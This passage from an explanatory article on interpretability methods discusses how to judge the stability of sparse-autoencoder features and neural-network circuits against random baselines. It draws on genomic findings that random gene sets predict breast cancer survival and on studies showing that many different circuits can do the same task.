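The same design would work for stability. Researchers could train two SAEs with different seeds on one randomised model and use the agreement between them as the baseline, much as the untrained classifier provided the baseline for token attributions.

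Some scores do pass tests of this kind. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared SAEs trained on an image model against an untrained SAE and random activations. The paper's own matching scores dropped sharply for both baselines. Another measure, CKNNA, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

### Random genes that predict survival

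*Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* reports a similarly surprising result from genomics. Venet, Dumont and Detours tested three gene lists unrelated to cancer, taken from studies of laughter after meals, the location of skin cells on the body, and the brains of mice that had lost fights. All three lists were significantly associated with survival among 295 breast cancer patients.

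The researchers then compared each of 47 published cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Eleven of the published signatures had a weaker association with survival than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes were significant predictors of survival.

This happens because many genes carry the same information. Fast cell division is a long-established sign of a poor prognosis, and 58% of the measured genes correlated with an index of cell division in these tumours. Almost any large set of genes therefore measures how fast the tumour's cells are dividing. When Venet and colleagues adjusted the data for this index, both the published and the random signatures lost most of their association with survival. The shared information also helps explain why Ein-Dor and colleagues found so many different blocks of 70 genes that predicted equally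 well.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three unrelated lists had only modest effects and that a real signature should also work in other groups of patients. The researchers it criticizes did test those three lists on only one group, but they repeated the comparison with random sets in a second, where at most 31% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

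Lists with few genes in common can make mostly the same predictions for individual patients. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled eight breast cancer datasets and built gene lists from separate samples. With 600 patients per sample, the lists overlapped by only 17% on average, but with just 300, their predictions agreed up to 95% of the time.

Signatures from different studies may agree less. *Prediction of breast cancer prognosis using gene set statistics provides signature stability* cites a comparison of nine published signatures that had similar accuracy but agreed on fewer than half of the individual predictions. That figure probably counts only patients for whom all nine agreed, so any two signatures could still have agreed on about 85% of patients. Either way, two lists with similar overall accuracy may not be interchangeable.

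### Different circuits that do the same job

Circuits can differ in the same harmless way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could test every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced its output without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. A search that returned a different one of these circuits on each run would have low stability, although every circuit would pass the usual test.

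*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should continue with D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits. Circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most of the token groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

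A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method could have detected one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, and confirmed that six of them used different components for each rule. Their method detected the difference in these models. It can't detect differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the copying task could still involve differences of those kinds.

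The way researchers run circuits can also hide differences between them. Many evaluations keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. Two different circuits can look equally faithful because the evaluation restores edges that each one lacks.

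Low stability is therefore evidence neither that an explanation is false nor that the varying features are harmlessly redundant. Bommert and Rahnenführer note that selections can vary because different features contain the same information, or because some features help only on one dataset. Performance on new data can distinguish the two. The unstable Llama Instruct circuits for the indirect-object task, for example, can't be dismissed as harmlessly redundant, because they disagreed with the full model on most prompts.

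Even when several circuits work equally well, low stability limits what a researcher can claim. It is compatible with the claim that the edges found are enough to produce the behaviour, but not with the claim that they are the only edges that can.

### What each additional check can show

| Check | Problem it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New starting weights in every run | Agreement inherited from a shared random start | Preferences built into the method |
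| The same method on an untrained model | Selections that depend on the text or architecture, not on learning | Learned parts that serve every task |
| Unrelated inputs, or shuffled labels | Selections that ignore the input or task | Whether the selected items affect the output |
| Faithfulness, compared with random sets of the same size and type | Stable selections that don't matter to the model | Other selections that work equally well |
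| Using one run's selection on another run's data | Different selections that do the same job | Which of them the model normally relies on |

The procedure that always returns the same 20 latents also has an overlap of 1 on the untrained model and on unrelated inputs, so its agreement is no higher than the baseline. But a constant selection can also be correct, because a model may need the same components for every task. Only a faithfulness test can distinguish that case from an artifact of the method, which is why Wu and colleagues checked that their more stable circuits still reproduced the model's behaviour.

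The faithfulness test needs its own random baseline, as the gene signatures show. If random sets of the same size do just as well, the result is little evidence that the particular items selected matter, no matter how often they are selected.
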